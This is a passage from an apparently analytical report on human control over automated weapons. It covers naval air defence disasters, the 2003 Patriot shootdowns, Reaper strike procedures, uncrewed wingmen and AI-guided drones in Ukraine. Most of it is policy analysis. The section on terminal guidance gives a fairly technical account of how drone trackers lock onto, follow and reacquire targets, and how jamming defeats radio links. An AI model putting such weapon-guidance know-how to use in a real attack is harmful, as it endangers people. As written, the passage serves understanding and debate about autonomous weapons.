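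In two disasters in the Persian Gulf in the late 1980s, human decisions went wrong in opposite ways. In May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles into the American frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. According to Bode and Watts, the crew had watched the aircraft for an hour, and the captain had decided not to engage. He had far more time than shown in the table, but he had to judge whether the pilot meant to attack, and a faster computer would not have revealed the pilot's intent.

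After the attack on the Stark, the United States loosened its rules of engagement in the Gulf. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later told Congress that captains who believed they were under threat were expected to act aggressively. This made another such attack less likely but raised the risk of firing on something harmless.

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and sent warnings by radio, but the pilot was probably not listening to those channels. The captain decided to fire at 10:51, four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

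The Pentagon's investigation, which Bode and Watts quote, found that the captain had "an extremely short decision window". But four minutes is longer than the 3-minute decision in this report's earlier example, and wrong information was as great a problem for the captain as lack of time. His crew told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the Aegis display showed that it was climbing, and an officer whose job included checking the reading did not check it. The most likely explanation for the error is that the crew looked up an old track number. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 had passed to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked it up would have found an aircraft losing height.

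The nearby frigate USS Sides did not have Aegis but had the same radar data. Its captain held fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". His specialists recognised the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired. The Sides's crew therefore judged correctly in the time available, although the aircraft did not seem to be heading for their ship.

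The computer had the altitude right, but an automated system would have spared the airliner only under some firing rules. A system limited to firing at objects flying just above the sea at missile speed would have ignored a climbing airliner, but if the rule had been to fire at any approaching aircraft that did not answer warnings, it would have destroyed the airliner, probably sooner than the crew did. Investigators found that Aegis had performed as designed. They thought stress had probably contributed to the crew's mistakes during the first combat deployment of an Aegis cruiser.

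### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, reported that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight as destroyed and the ninth as probably destroyed. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Friendly aircraft were therefore the targets in two of eleven engagements, or 18%, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

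The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, so more objects could fit them. The battery's crew sent an IFF challenge and received no answer. Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its rules of engagement for self-defence and that the failure of the Tornado's IFF equipment was one of several contributory factors.

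A person did make this decision, and in an account cited by Bode and Watts it was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. The crew had about a minute, and the British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The lieutenant apparently had the power to refuse but little basis for doing so. An aircraft that didn't answer might be hostile, or its equipment might be broken. The Iranian airliner's silence 15 years earlier had also been ambiguous, and both crews took the lack of an answer as a sign of danger.

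On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot's instruments indicated that a radar had targeted him. He fired on the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody died. The Defense Science Board cautioned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes, but it identified poor IFF performance, which training exercises had already revealed. It also identified weak links between air defence units and wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

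The board's figures also show why a small error rate mattered so much. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots mistakenly shot down two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But the Patriots engaged only nine real missiles, so the two errors made up 18% of all engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two errors would have been about 0.2% of the total. The board considered the largely automatic procedure appropriate for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

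Patriot crews had trained for heavy attacks. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years focusing mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". The Army had also cut training and put less experienced people in Patriot crews because it trusted the automatic mode, partly because of the system's publicised success in the 1991 Gulf War. According to official statistics, Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional investigation put the total below 9%.

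After the shootdowns, the United States partly reversed the automation by requiring Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the air force before engaging. Hawley says this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile leaves too little time to ask. The United States accepted the slower response to avoid shooting down its own aircraft, so a military can resist the pressure to automate even when time is very short. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control over the battery's main actions, which it said would need new software, displays and training. Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service, which suggests that such changes are easier to make during design.

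Requiring permission from above can also fail when a crew cannot reach headquarters. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Russian-made Tor-M1 missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. An Iranian commander said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and tried to get authorisation, but could not get through because the network was jammed or overloaded. He said the operator then had about ten seconds to decide. This account comes from the force responsible for the shootdown, so it may be self-serving. If it is accurate, losing contact with headquarters did not prevent the launch, because the operator could fire without permission.

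### Whether practice has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems from open sources and studied in detail four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that successive upgrades have changed the operator's job from controlling the weapon to supervising it, a role they call "minimal but impossibly complex". A supervisor may have nothing to do for hours and then have only seconds to recognise that the software is wrong, without the practice that comes from doing the work by hand.

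They also argue that states have operated these weapons for decades while rarely discussing how little the operator can do, and that this has made a low standard of human control a norm, or shared idea of what is acceptable. They think this norm could undermine negotiations over a treaty on autonomous weapons.

A 2014 statement to the British Parliament shows how the standard for human authorisation might weaken. Lord Astor, speaking for the Ministry of Defence, said that a human authorises every release of weapons in British operations, including those by the Phalanx gun. If a crew puts the gun in automatic mode, the statement is true only if switching it on counts as authorising every shot that follows.

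The evidence for a norm is thinner than the evidence about operators. The catalogue relies partly on manufacturers' marketing and records what systems can do, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that armed forces may not use the automatic features. They chose the four detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so these cannot show how often supervision works. Governments that say nothing about a practice may accept it, or may only want to keep it secret. In 2003, American officials treated the Patriot's automatic procedure as a fault and demanded more human involvement, which is evidence against a steady decline in human control. Bode and Watts reply that such changes were tactical and that nobody asked whether so much automation was desirable.

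The main counterargument comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, even though it wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. In 2020 it wrote that systems such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to allow meaningful human control. They work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions rather than people, and a human can override them. On this view, the important decision is where and when to switch the weapon on.

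This argument is persuasive for a Phalanx on the open sea. Few harmless objects fly at a ship just above the waves at 300 metres per second, so an officer can foresee most of what the gun will shoot at. It is much less persuasive for the Patriot in 2003. The airspace was crowded with friendly aircraft, and the rule that the battery could defend itself against missiles did not protect a Tornado that the software had misclassified as a missile, because a limit on targets works only as well as the system can recognise them. The override was also of little use, because the crew had no independent way to check the software.

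The limits can also widen over time. The US Navy's original fact sheet describes the Phalanx as a defence against anti-ship missiles and fixed-wing aircraft. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the later Block 1B can also engage hovering aircraft and small boats, which often have people aboard. NAVSEA, the navy's engineering command, reports that the gun has been adapted to defend against rockets and mortars on land. The Russian AK-630M-2, a similar naval gun, can reportedly fire at exposed troops on shore.

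A weapon can be given a wider range of targets without reducing human control. According to *Last line of defense*, a page by the Phalanx's manufacturer, RTX, Block 1B added control stations where operators can identify a target visually before engaging it. A fast missile crosses the gun's effective range in less than 2 seconds, but a speedboat travelling at 20 metres per second takes 74, so a sailor has time to look at the picture and decide whether to fire.

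## Predator, Reaper and uncrewed wingmen

A ship's crew has only seconds to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile, while the crew of a Predator or a Reaper can often watch a target for hours from a building on another continent. Both are propeller-driven American drones made by General Atomics. The United States began firing missiles from the Predator in combat in 2001 and from the larger Reaper in 2007. People have continued to make the firing decisions for both, which suggests that taking the crew out of an aircraft is not enough to push people out of those decisions.

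### How a Reaper strike works

A pilot flies the aircraft, and a sensor operator controls its camera and laser. They sit side by side in a ground control station, often in the United States, and communicate with the aircraft through a satellite. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 km above the equator, so a command travels at least 72,000 km to the satellite and back down, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. Video of the result must make the same journey back, so distance alone delays what the crew sees by nearly half a second. Processing the video and passing it between continents take longer. In *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, the Royal Air Force officer Guy Edwards puts the usual delay at 1 to 5 seconds.

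Before a planned strike, the crew watches the vehicle or building while intelligence analysts study the same video. Staff carry out the usual checks of the target step, a military lawyer advises, and a commander approves or refuses the attack. If the Reaper is supporting troops on the ground, a controller with those troops usually clears the attack. The sensor operator then points the laser at the target and the pilot fires a Hellfire missile, which steers towards the reflected light. The missile may fly for 20 or 30 seconds, and for much of that time the crew can still divert it somewhere harmless by moving the laser.

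The delay would be a serious problem for an operator following a moving target by hand. A truck driving at 15 metres per second travels 15 to 75 metres before the crew's correction reaches the aircraft. Tracking software on the aircraft receives the picture without this delay and can keep the camera and laser on the truck, so the crew only has to choose the truck and decide whether to fire.

### What the Air Force automated instead

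The satellite delay created pressure to automate landing. An aircraft approaching the runway at 50 metres per second travels up to 250 metres before a distant pilot's correction takes effect. The U.S. Air Force therefore kept a second crew near the runway to take off and land by direct radio link. Its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) scheduled a demonstration of automatic take-off and landing on the Reaper for 2010, and later Reapers can do both. The aircraft can also follow a programmed route and circle over a fixed point without anyone steering.

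Crews were also scarce. Under the plan, one pilot would control several aircraft during the quiet parts of a mission, which was expected to cut the number of operators needed for transit flights by up to 40%. Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the service's work on remotely piloted aircraft, later said that having people physically fly Predators and Reapers "can't happen in the future". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, he wanted to move the pilot from "in the loop" to "on the loop", in charge of a fleet of small aircraft that largely operate by themselves. But he said a human would still decide on airstrikes.

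The aircraft also produced far more video than analysts could study. The 2009 plan said that most of it "falls on the floor" after its first use, and proposed automating the processing and analysis. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which trained software to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone video.

In each case the Air Force automated whatever was in short supply, which fits the bottleneck claim. This also explains why the Air Force did not automate firing. Pulling the trigger took almost none of the crew's time, and approving a strike took much less time than finding and watching the target.

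### The forecast for 2047

The Air Force's planners expected automation to reach weapon release eventually. They wrote in 2009 that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, and that by 2047 technology could reduce the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting to "micro or nano-seconds". They listed automatic target engagement among the technologies for fiscal years 2025 to 2047. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009), the plan included uncrewed wingmen that would fire air-to-air or air-to-ground weapons autonomously.

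The planners said political and military leaders would first have to decide whether machines should have this ability, in what circumstances, and who would answer for mistakes. Commanders could vary the degree of autonomy by mission and by phase within a mission, and people would keep the power to override the machine. The planners also wanted to keep crewed aircraft in case the country lacked "the political will to use autonomous strikes".

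Other forecasters were cautious about dates. Edwards quotes a British military assessment that predicted uncrewed aircraft would find and attack moving targets on their own, though probably not much before 2030. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) replaced the 2009 plan after less than five years.

The period for automatic engagement began only in October 2024, so it is too early to call the whole forecast wrong. It can no longer come true for the Predator, which the Air Force retired in 2018 while people still made the decision to fire. The Reaper has been in combat for almost two decades and still depends on its crew to fire.

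### Why nobody needed the extra seconds

If a crew watches a house for six hours, a 5-second delay is about 0.02% of that time. Legal review need not add any time, since the lawyer can work while the camera is running. Often the crew is waiting for something that a computer can't speed up, such as a suspect leaving a building where children live.

Some missions were also urgent, because troops under fire might need a missile within minutes or a suspect might drive into a crowded market. Placing a controller with the troops shortened the chain of approval while keeping a person in it. This was one of the remedies for a shortage of time described earlier, and it was possible because the Reaper could stay overhead until someone answered.

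That depended on the enemy being unable to shoot it down. In 2009 the planners warned that their procedures for flying drones in combat were based on operations in airspace the United States controlled, and that this control could not be "taken for granted". Yemen's Houthi forces have since shot down several Reapers. But letting a Reaper fire without approval would not have saved it from a missile, so these losses created little pressure to automate the firing decision. They were a stronger reason to buy aircraft that are cheaper or harder to hit.

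In *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?*, written at the US Naval War College, Hilliker (2010) argues that a robot that kills the wrong person could do disproportionate damage to a counterinsurgency campaign, which depends on winning over the population. He recommends autonomous lethal robots only when reducing casualties matters more than avoiding that damage. By this test, the case for an autonomous Reaper is very weak because its crew is already safe. Automating the decision to fire would add the risk of a scandal and protect hardly anyone.

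Hilliker also describes an uncrewed aircraft that attacks by itself, the Israeli Harpy. Before launch, a person sets the area and the type of target. The Harpy then flies there, searches for an air defence radar's signal and dives into the radar with a 32 kg warhead. Its targets are in defended airspace, may switch off at any moment and give off a distinctive signal. A Reaper crew in Afghanistan, by contrast, had to judge whether a man with a shovel was burying a bomb or digging a ditch. This suggests that whether an attack is automated depends more on the kind of target than on whether anyone is aboard the aircraft.

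People can misjudge a target even when they have hours to decide. On 29 August 2021 the Americans operating a Reaper over Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours, believing that its driver was helping to prepare an attack. The driver worked for an American aid organisation, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The people involved had time to think and the power to refuse, but they misread what they saw and lacked reliable information, which is the concern of this report's fourth question.

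American policy on autonomous weapons may also have kept the decision with the crew. The Reaper's use doesn't show how strong that policy is, because the Air Force gave up almost nothing by following it. Air combat is a harder test of the policy, because waiting for a person to decide might lose the fight.

### Software learns to dogfight

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had written programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in close combat using only guns. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in the simulator and won all five rounds.

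The conditions favoured the software. The simulator gave the programs perfect information about the opponent's position and movement, whereas the pilot had to keep the opponent in sight through a virtual-reality headset. Heron's program also made head-on gun attacks, which air forces prohibit in training because the aircraft may collide. The trials are good evidence that software can out-manoeuvre and out-aim a skilled pilot when it knows exactly where the target is. They did not test whether it could find an aircraft with real sensors or tell an enemy from a friend.

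The next tests used a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that software can fly it. In 2023 AI programs flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard who could take over. DARPA reported that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other, nose to nose, at 1,200 miles an hour. Neither fired a weapon, and the Air Force did not announce which side won.

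Flights in April 2026 dealt with part of the information problem. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that the X-62A made 27 intercepts of a live T-38 training jet over eight flights. An infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked the T-38 and passed the data to an AI program, which flew the aircraft into position to attack. Earlier tests had used simulated target data. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* describes a parallel programme that evaluated safety rules meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits its operator has set.

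These flights were intercepts of a known aircraft in test airspace, so the program did not have to work out whether the T-38 was hostile. Reaching a firing position is also a separate task from deciding to fire. Lockheed Martin makes the AI and the sensor pod, so it has an interest in presenting the flights as a success. Even so, the use of real sensor data makes the result more relevant to combat than a perfect score in a simulator.

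The X-62A has also been used to test AI that evades missiles. Army Recognition suggests that such software might eventually perform evasive manoeuvres that a pilot has authorised in advance. Dodging a missile may be the most urgent task in air combat, and it can be automated without letting a machine choose targets.

### What an uncrewed wingman does

An uncrewed wingman is a jet-powered drone that accompanies crewed fighters and carries extra missiles or sensors. The US Air Force calls its version the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Two models are in the first phase: General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which began flight tests in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which followed in October. The service ordered both into production in June 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). For the 2027 fiscal year, it has asked for nearly $1 billion to buy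 wingmen and $1.37 billion for research and development.

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. By October an F-22 fighter pilot had directed a YFQ-44A from the air, according to *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026). The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons Bay* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants at least 500 first-phase wingmen by 2032, and that Turkey and Australia have fired missiles from similar aircraft.

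Software flies the aircraft, so the human operator can assign tasks without steering. Onboard sensors can find and track other aircraft and share what they detect. Weapon release is supposed to stay with a person. The U.S. Air Force states in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, its announcement of the July shot, that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one.

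In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said the tests confirmed that the aircraft can carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Air Data News takes this to mean that a person authorises the attack and the aircraft then performs it within limits set by that person.

How much control this leaves the pilot depends on the limits. A pilot might order the wingman to attack a particular aircraft and let the software choose the best moment to fire. Because the pilot selected the target, the weapon would still be semi-autonomous under the American directive. If the pilot instead told it to attack any hostile aircraft in a 50 km square during the next ten minutes, the machine would be selecting the targets. The pilot would have defined the parameters in both cases, but the second order seems hard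 to reconcile with the Air Force's rule. White did not say how broad the parameters could be.

How long the rule will last is also uncertain. Earlier in 2026, officials said humans would keep the authority to release weapons "through the developmental testing process", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*. The July announcement has no such time limit and calls human oversight a "foundational principle" of the programme. This commitment is stronger, but the Air Force could still revise it once the aircraft are in service.

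### Whether air combat changes the pressure

Edwards argues that remote control will become too slow as weapons get faster. He writes that an uncrewed aircraft facing a supersonic missile would have to react in milliseconds, but a remote link adds a delay of 1 to 5 seconds. The table applies the 5-second delay to three situations. The first two use invented distances and speeds, and the third uses the figures from the X-62A's dogfights.

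| Situation | Distance | Closing speed | Time until they meet | Share lost to a 5-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fighter at long range | 60 km | 600 m/s | 100 s | 5% |
| Incoming missile | 10 km | 1,000 m/s | 10 s | 50% |
| Nose-to-nose pass in a dogfight | 610 m | 540 m/s | 1.1 s | All of it |

At long range, a person could approve a shot even over a slow satellite link, although they would have to decide well before the aircraft met. Edwards is right that a distant operator would use up much of the time available to escape a missile detected 10 km away, though milliseconds seem an exaggeration. Automating the evasion would solve that problem. The dogfight is the only case in which the delay makes it impossible to approve a shot at the moment it becomes available.

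Putting the operator in a nearby fighter, as the F-22 test did, removes most of the communication delay. A radio signal crosses 50 km in less than a fifth of a millisecond, although the equipment adds some time. The pilot still needs a few seconds to think. Before a dogfight, the pilot could approve an attack on a specific aircraft and leave the timing of the shot to the software. Wingmen may also avoid dogfights altogether, since the missile in both American tests can hit targets well beyond visual range.

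A larger problem may be that one pilot has to supervise several aircraft while flying another. Suppose four wingmen each find a different enemy fighter 60 km away at once, and the pilot needs 15 seconds to judge each one. The pilot gives the fourth approval after a minute, when the last enemy is only 24 km away. A faster radio would not help, because the delay comes from the pilot's decisions. The pilot could approve all four attacks together, have a second person share the work, or control fewer wingmen.

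Large fleets make that last option less attractive. Besides the 500 wingmen, the Air Force plans to field 500 cheaper replacements for the Reaper by 2032, according to *500 adet harp uçağı için seri üretime geçildi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. If each replacement needed a pilot and a sensor operator, flying them all at once would take 1,000 people per shift. The Air Force therefore has a strong reason to automate flying and sensing. Once it has, the number of attacks that people can properly judge may limit how many aircraft it can use.

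Jamming would add to the pressure. A Reaper over Afghanistan rarely faced an enemy who could cut its link, but a wingman built to fight a modern air force must expect jamming. Under the 2026 rule, a wingman cut off from its operator could not begin a new attack. The same problem has already affected much smaller drones in Ukraine.

Air combat therefore creates pressure to automate that Reaper missions mostly lacked, but satellite delay is probably the smallest part of it. High closing speeds make delay dangerous, and the number of aircraft and the risk of losing contact give the service reasons to let one approval cover more. Edwards thought that requiring human authority before each use of lethal force might prove untenable where decisions had to be very fast, and that people would more likely oversee the system by setting its parameters. A force could go a long way in that direction by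 letting pilots approve larger areas for longer periods, and still describe them as being in control.

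## Drones in Ukraine

Early in the war in Ukraine, a pilot flew each small attack drone by radio until it hit something. Jammers then began cutting the radio link shortly before impact, so makers added software that finishes an attack on a target the pilot has picked. Some newer drones look for a type of target by themselves. Both armies still use the older methods too, and the operator makes different decisions with each.

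### Flying by hand

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four propellers, whose pilot steers by live video from an onboard camera. Hobbyists raced them before soldiers began fitting them with explosives and crashing them into vehicles and trenches. A one-way attack drone can cost as little as $400, according to another opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. Ukrainian companies built more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.

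The pilot of an FPV drone makes every decision after take-off. A reconnaissance drone may report a vehicle, but the FPV pilot has to find it again, judge what it is and steer the drone until impact. The pilot can turn away at any point before then.

Flying a first-person-view (FPV) drone by hand is difficult. The pilot controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle, and the signal can lag by two to three seconds. Operators told CSIS that most missions by small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically succeed only 30 to 50% of the time.

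### When the link fails

A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal by transmitting on the same frequencies. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels, so a jammer near the drone can overpower a distant pilot's signal. If a drone is 10 km from its pilot and 250 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jamming is (10,000 / 250)² = 1,600 times stronger at the drone than the pilot's commands. The link therefore tends to fail just before impact. The drone then either falls or keeps flying straight, according to Reuters' *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (2024).

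Russian units use portable jammers with a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger stations to cover wide areas, according to CSIS. Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukraine's own drones. Armies once kept jammers for their most valuable equipment, but The Christian Science Monitor reports that they have become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. Heavy jamming stops roughly nine out of ten manually flown FPV drones, according to Resilience Media.

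Terrain can break the link even without jamming. By the horizon formula used earlier for ships, a pilot with an antenna 4 metres up can reach a drone up to 49 km away over flat ground if the drone is flying at 100 metres. When the drone dives to 1 metre, the limit drops to 12 km, and hills and buildings shorten it further.

Armies can maintain the link to a drone without taking any decisions away from the pilot. Radios can hop between frequencies, and a second drone can relay the signal over a hill. In 2024 Russia introduced drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them, according to a timeline by Euromaidan Press (2025). A radio jammer can't block a signal inside a cable, so the pilot can watch the target and steer the drone away right up to impact. But the spool adds weight, and the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

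### How terminal guidance works

With terminal guidance, a drone no longer needs a link to its pilot at the end of its flight. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a terminal guidance module with a camera and a small computer that fits on the front of a common FPV drone. It costs about $50 to $100. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over the flying.

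Software of this kind first has to lock onto the image, typically by storing the pixels inside the square as a pattern to look for. This works only if the target covers enough pixels. An object of width w at distance D covers about fw/D pixels, where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. For a camera 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree view, f is 320, so a 7-metre truck seen from the side at 500 metres is only 4 or 5 pixels wide. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, f is about 1,660, so the same truck is 23 pixels wide and much easier to follow.

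Perhaps 30 times a second, the tracking software searches a new frame near the truck's last position for the patch that best matches the stored pattern, and a second program steers the drone towards it. The truck grows on screen from 23 pixels to 230 as the distance shrinks from 500 metres to 50, so the software has to keep updating the pattern. Each update may include a little of the road or a bush, and after many updates the square can slide off the truck. The Fourth Law reduces this problem with a neural network, a program trained on examples, which keeps redrawing the target's outline.

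Smoke, trees or deep shadow can hide the target. When the best match becomes too weak, a tracker can stop updating the pattern, estimate the truck's position from its last speed, and search a widening area around that point. A truck hidden for 2 seconds at 15 metres per second should reappear 30 metres further on, if it has kept going straight. If a different truck is closer to that point, the software may lock onto it instead. If nothing matches, the drone might fly on to the estimated point or break off the attack, depending on its design. A tracker that will lock onto any similar vehicle has begun to select targets, but Ukrainian makers encrypt their software, so outsiders can't easily check what a particular module does.

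The pilot of a guided drone still chooses the target, but has to do so earlier. The Fourth Law's module steers for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. Another company's kit, ZIR, locks on from 1 km away, which is 40 seconds before impact at that speed. With a widely used module called VGI-9, the pilot can adjust the aim slightly during the dive if the link still works. If the link is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the target. Such a drone would normally count as semi-autonomous under the American directive, and its pilot is in the loop, but the pilot can't stop the attack in the last 20 or 40 seconds.

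### What the hit rates measure

Writers on these drones often repeat that 10 to 20% of attacks succeed without terminal guidance and 70 to 80% succeed with it. These figures appear to come from the CSIS study. Breaking Defense (2025) repeated the resulting claim that guided drones are three or four times as likely to hit.

CSIS took both rates from interviews rather than measuring them. Its researcher, Kateryna Bondar, spoke to people in the Ukrainian armed forces and in drone companies, and several of them agreed on the numbers. The companies had an interest in the higher rate. A strike also counted as a success if it hit within a "reasonable radius", which might disable a tank without destroying it. The lower rate describes ordinary pilots better than highly skilled ones, for whom CSIS gives a rate of 30 to 50%. The higher rate, 70 to 80%, is between 1.4 and 2.7 times that.

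The 80% figure began as a forecast made in a July 2024 Reuters interview by Max Makarchuk, the head of AI at Brave1, a Ukrainian government agency that supports defence technology. Later evidence comes mostly from users of The Fourth Law's module or from the company. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) gives preliminary data from one brigade, and Litnarovych, writing for UNITED24 Media, quotes the company's chief executive.

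| Source | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 30–50%, or as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | An official's estimate and prediction |
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with soldiers and companies |
| DroneXL | 20% | 80% | Preliminary data from one brigade |
| Litnarovych | Not given | 2 to 4 times as effective | The maker's claim |
| RBC-Ukraine | Not given | 10 hits in 10 launches | A unit's first test launches |

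The brigade's data come closest to a measurement. The ten test launches are too few to establish much, since a drone that hits 75% of the time would hit on all ten launches in about one in 18 such tests. A fair test would send guided and manual drones against similar targets under similar jamming and count every launch.

Counting every launch matters because terminal guidance affects only the end of the flight. If 30% of drones crash, run out of battery or never find a target, even perfect guidance can't raise the success rate above 70%. A rate of 80% per launch requires at least 80% of drones to get within sight of a target and lock on, so some of the higher claims may count only the drones that got that far. Front-line commanders reported mixed results to Forbes. Euromaidan Press summarised the Forbes article in March 2025 and wrote in its headline that human pilots remained superior.

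The module can be worth buying even if the claims about it are exaggerated. At a hit rate of 10%, $400 drones cost $4,000 per hit. DroneXL puts the price of the module at about $70, so it lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate above 11.75%. At 75%, each hit costs about $630 and takes the pilot one or two flights instead of ten.

Ukraine nevertheless started small. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Bondar estimated that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense, but this estimate doesn't show how many were delivered.

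### Operators under fire

FPV pilots work close to the front, and Reuters describes them as a priority target for the enemy. In a passage on attacks by Rubicon, Russia's elite drone unit, the Cipher Brief article reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in one week. The figure is weak evidence because the article names neither the brigade nor a source.

Ukraine also struggles to replace the people it loses. When Mykhailo Fedorov became defence minister, he disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and that 2 million men of military age were evading mobilisation. Front-line units are reportedly at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and some are as low as 30%.

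Fedorov said Ukraine "needs to remove UAV [drone] operators from the battlefield". His near-term goal was to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, and his ultimate goal was full autonomy. Moving the operators would protect them and leave every decision with them, as with the crews who already fly Reaper drones remotely. Ukraine has done something similar with armed ground robots, which held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025 while people controlled them from safe locations.

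But a pilot in a distant city depends even more on a working link, so jamming makes it harder to protect operators by moving them farther away. This strengthens the case for drones that don't need an operator.

Terminal guidance makes operators easier to replace, because soldiers can learn to use the automatic features in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS. But someone still has to fly each drone to within sight of its target. Serhiy Kupriienko, chief executive of the Ukrainian software company Swarmer, told Reuters that pilots struggled to run more than five drones at once and that AI could handle hundreds. He was promoting his own product, which soldiers had tried only experimentally by then. In his design, a person still approves the strikes.

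### Drones that look for their own targets

Like the Israeli Harpy, some newer drones search an area set before launch for a type of target, but they use a camera to look for objects such as trucks or fuel tanks. The operator doesn't choose which object the drone hits.

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which The New York Times investigated. Operators programmed a small fixed-wing drone, a Molniya, to fly to a particular filling station. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of the investigation, reports that the drone's software then selected an object there, most likely propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that before reaching its target, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded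 near people sheltering below, killing three of them.

Several pieces of evidence point to autonomous target selection. The drones had no antennas, and Ukrainian air defence officials said the group of about six emitted no radio traffic. The onboard computers were unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain maps and the code listing which types of object to attack. The American company Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin modules. However, the investigators belong to one side in the war, and Nvidia could confirm only the hardware. The hardware proves little by itself, because CSIS describes the Vector, a reconnaissance drone that carries the same type of computer and whose German maker insists on keeping people in the loop.

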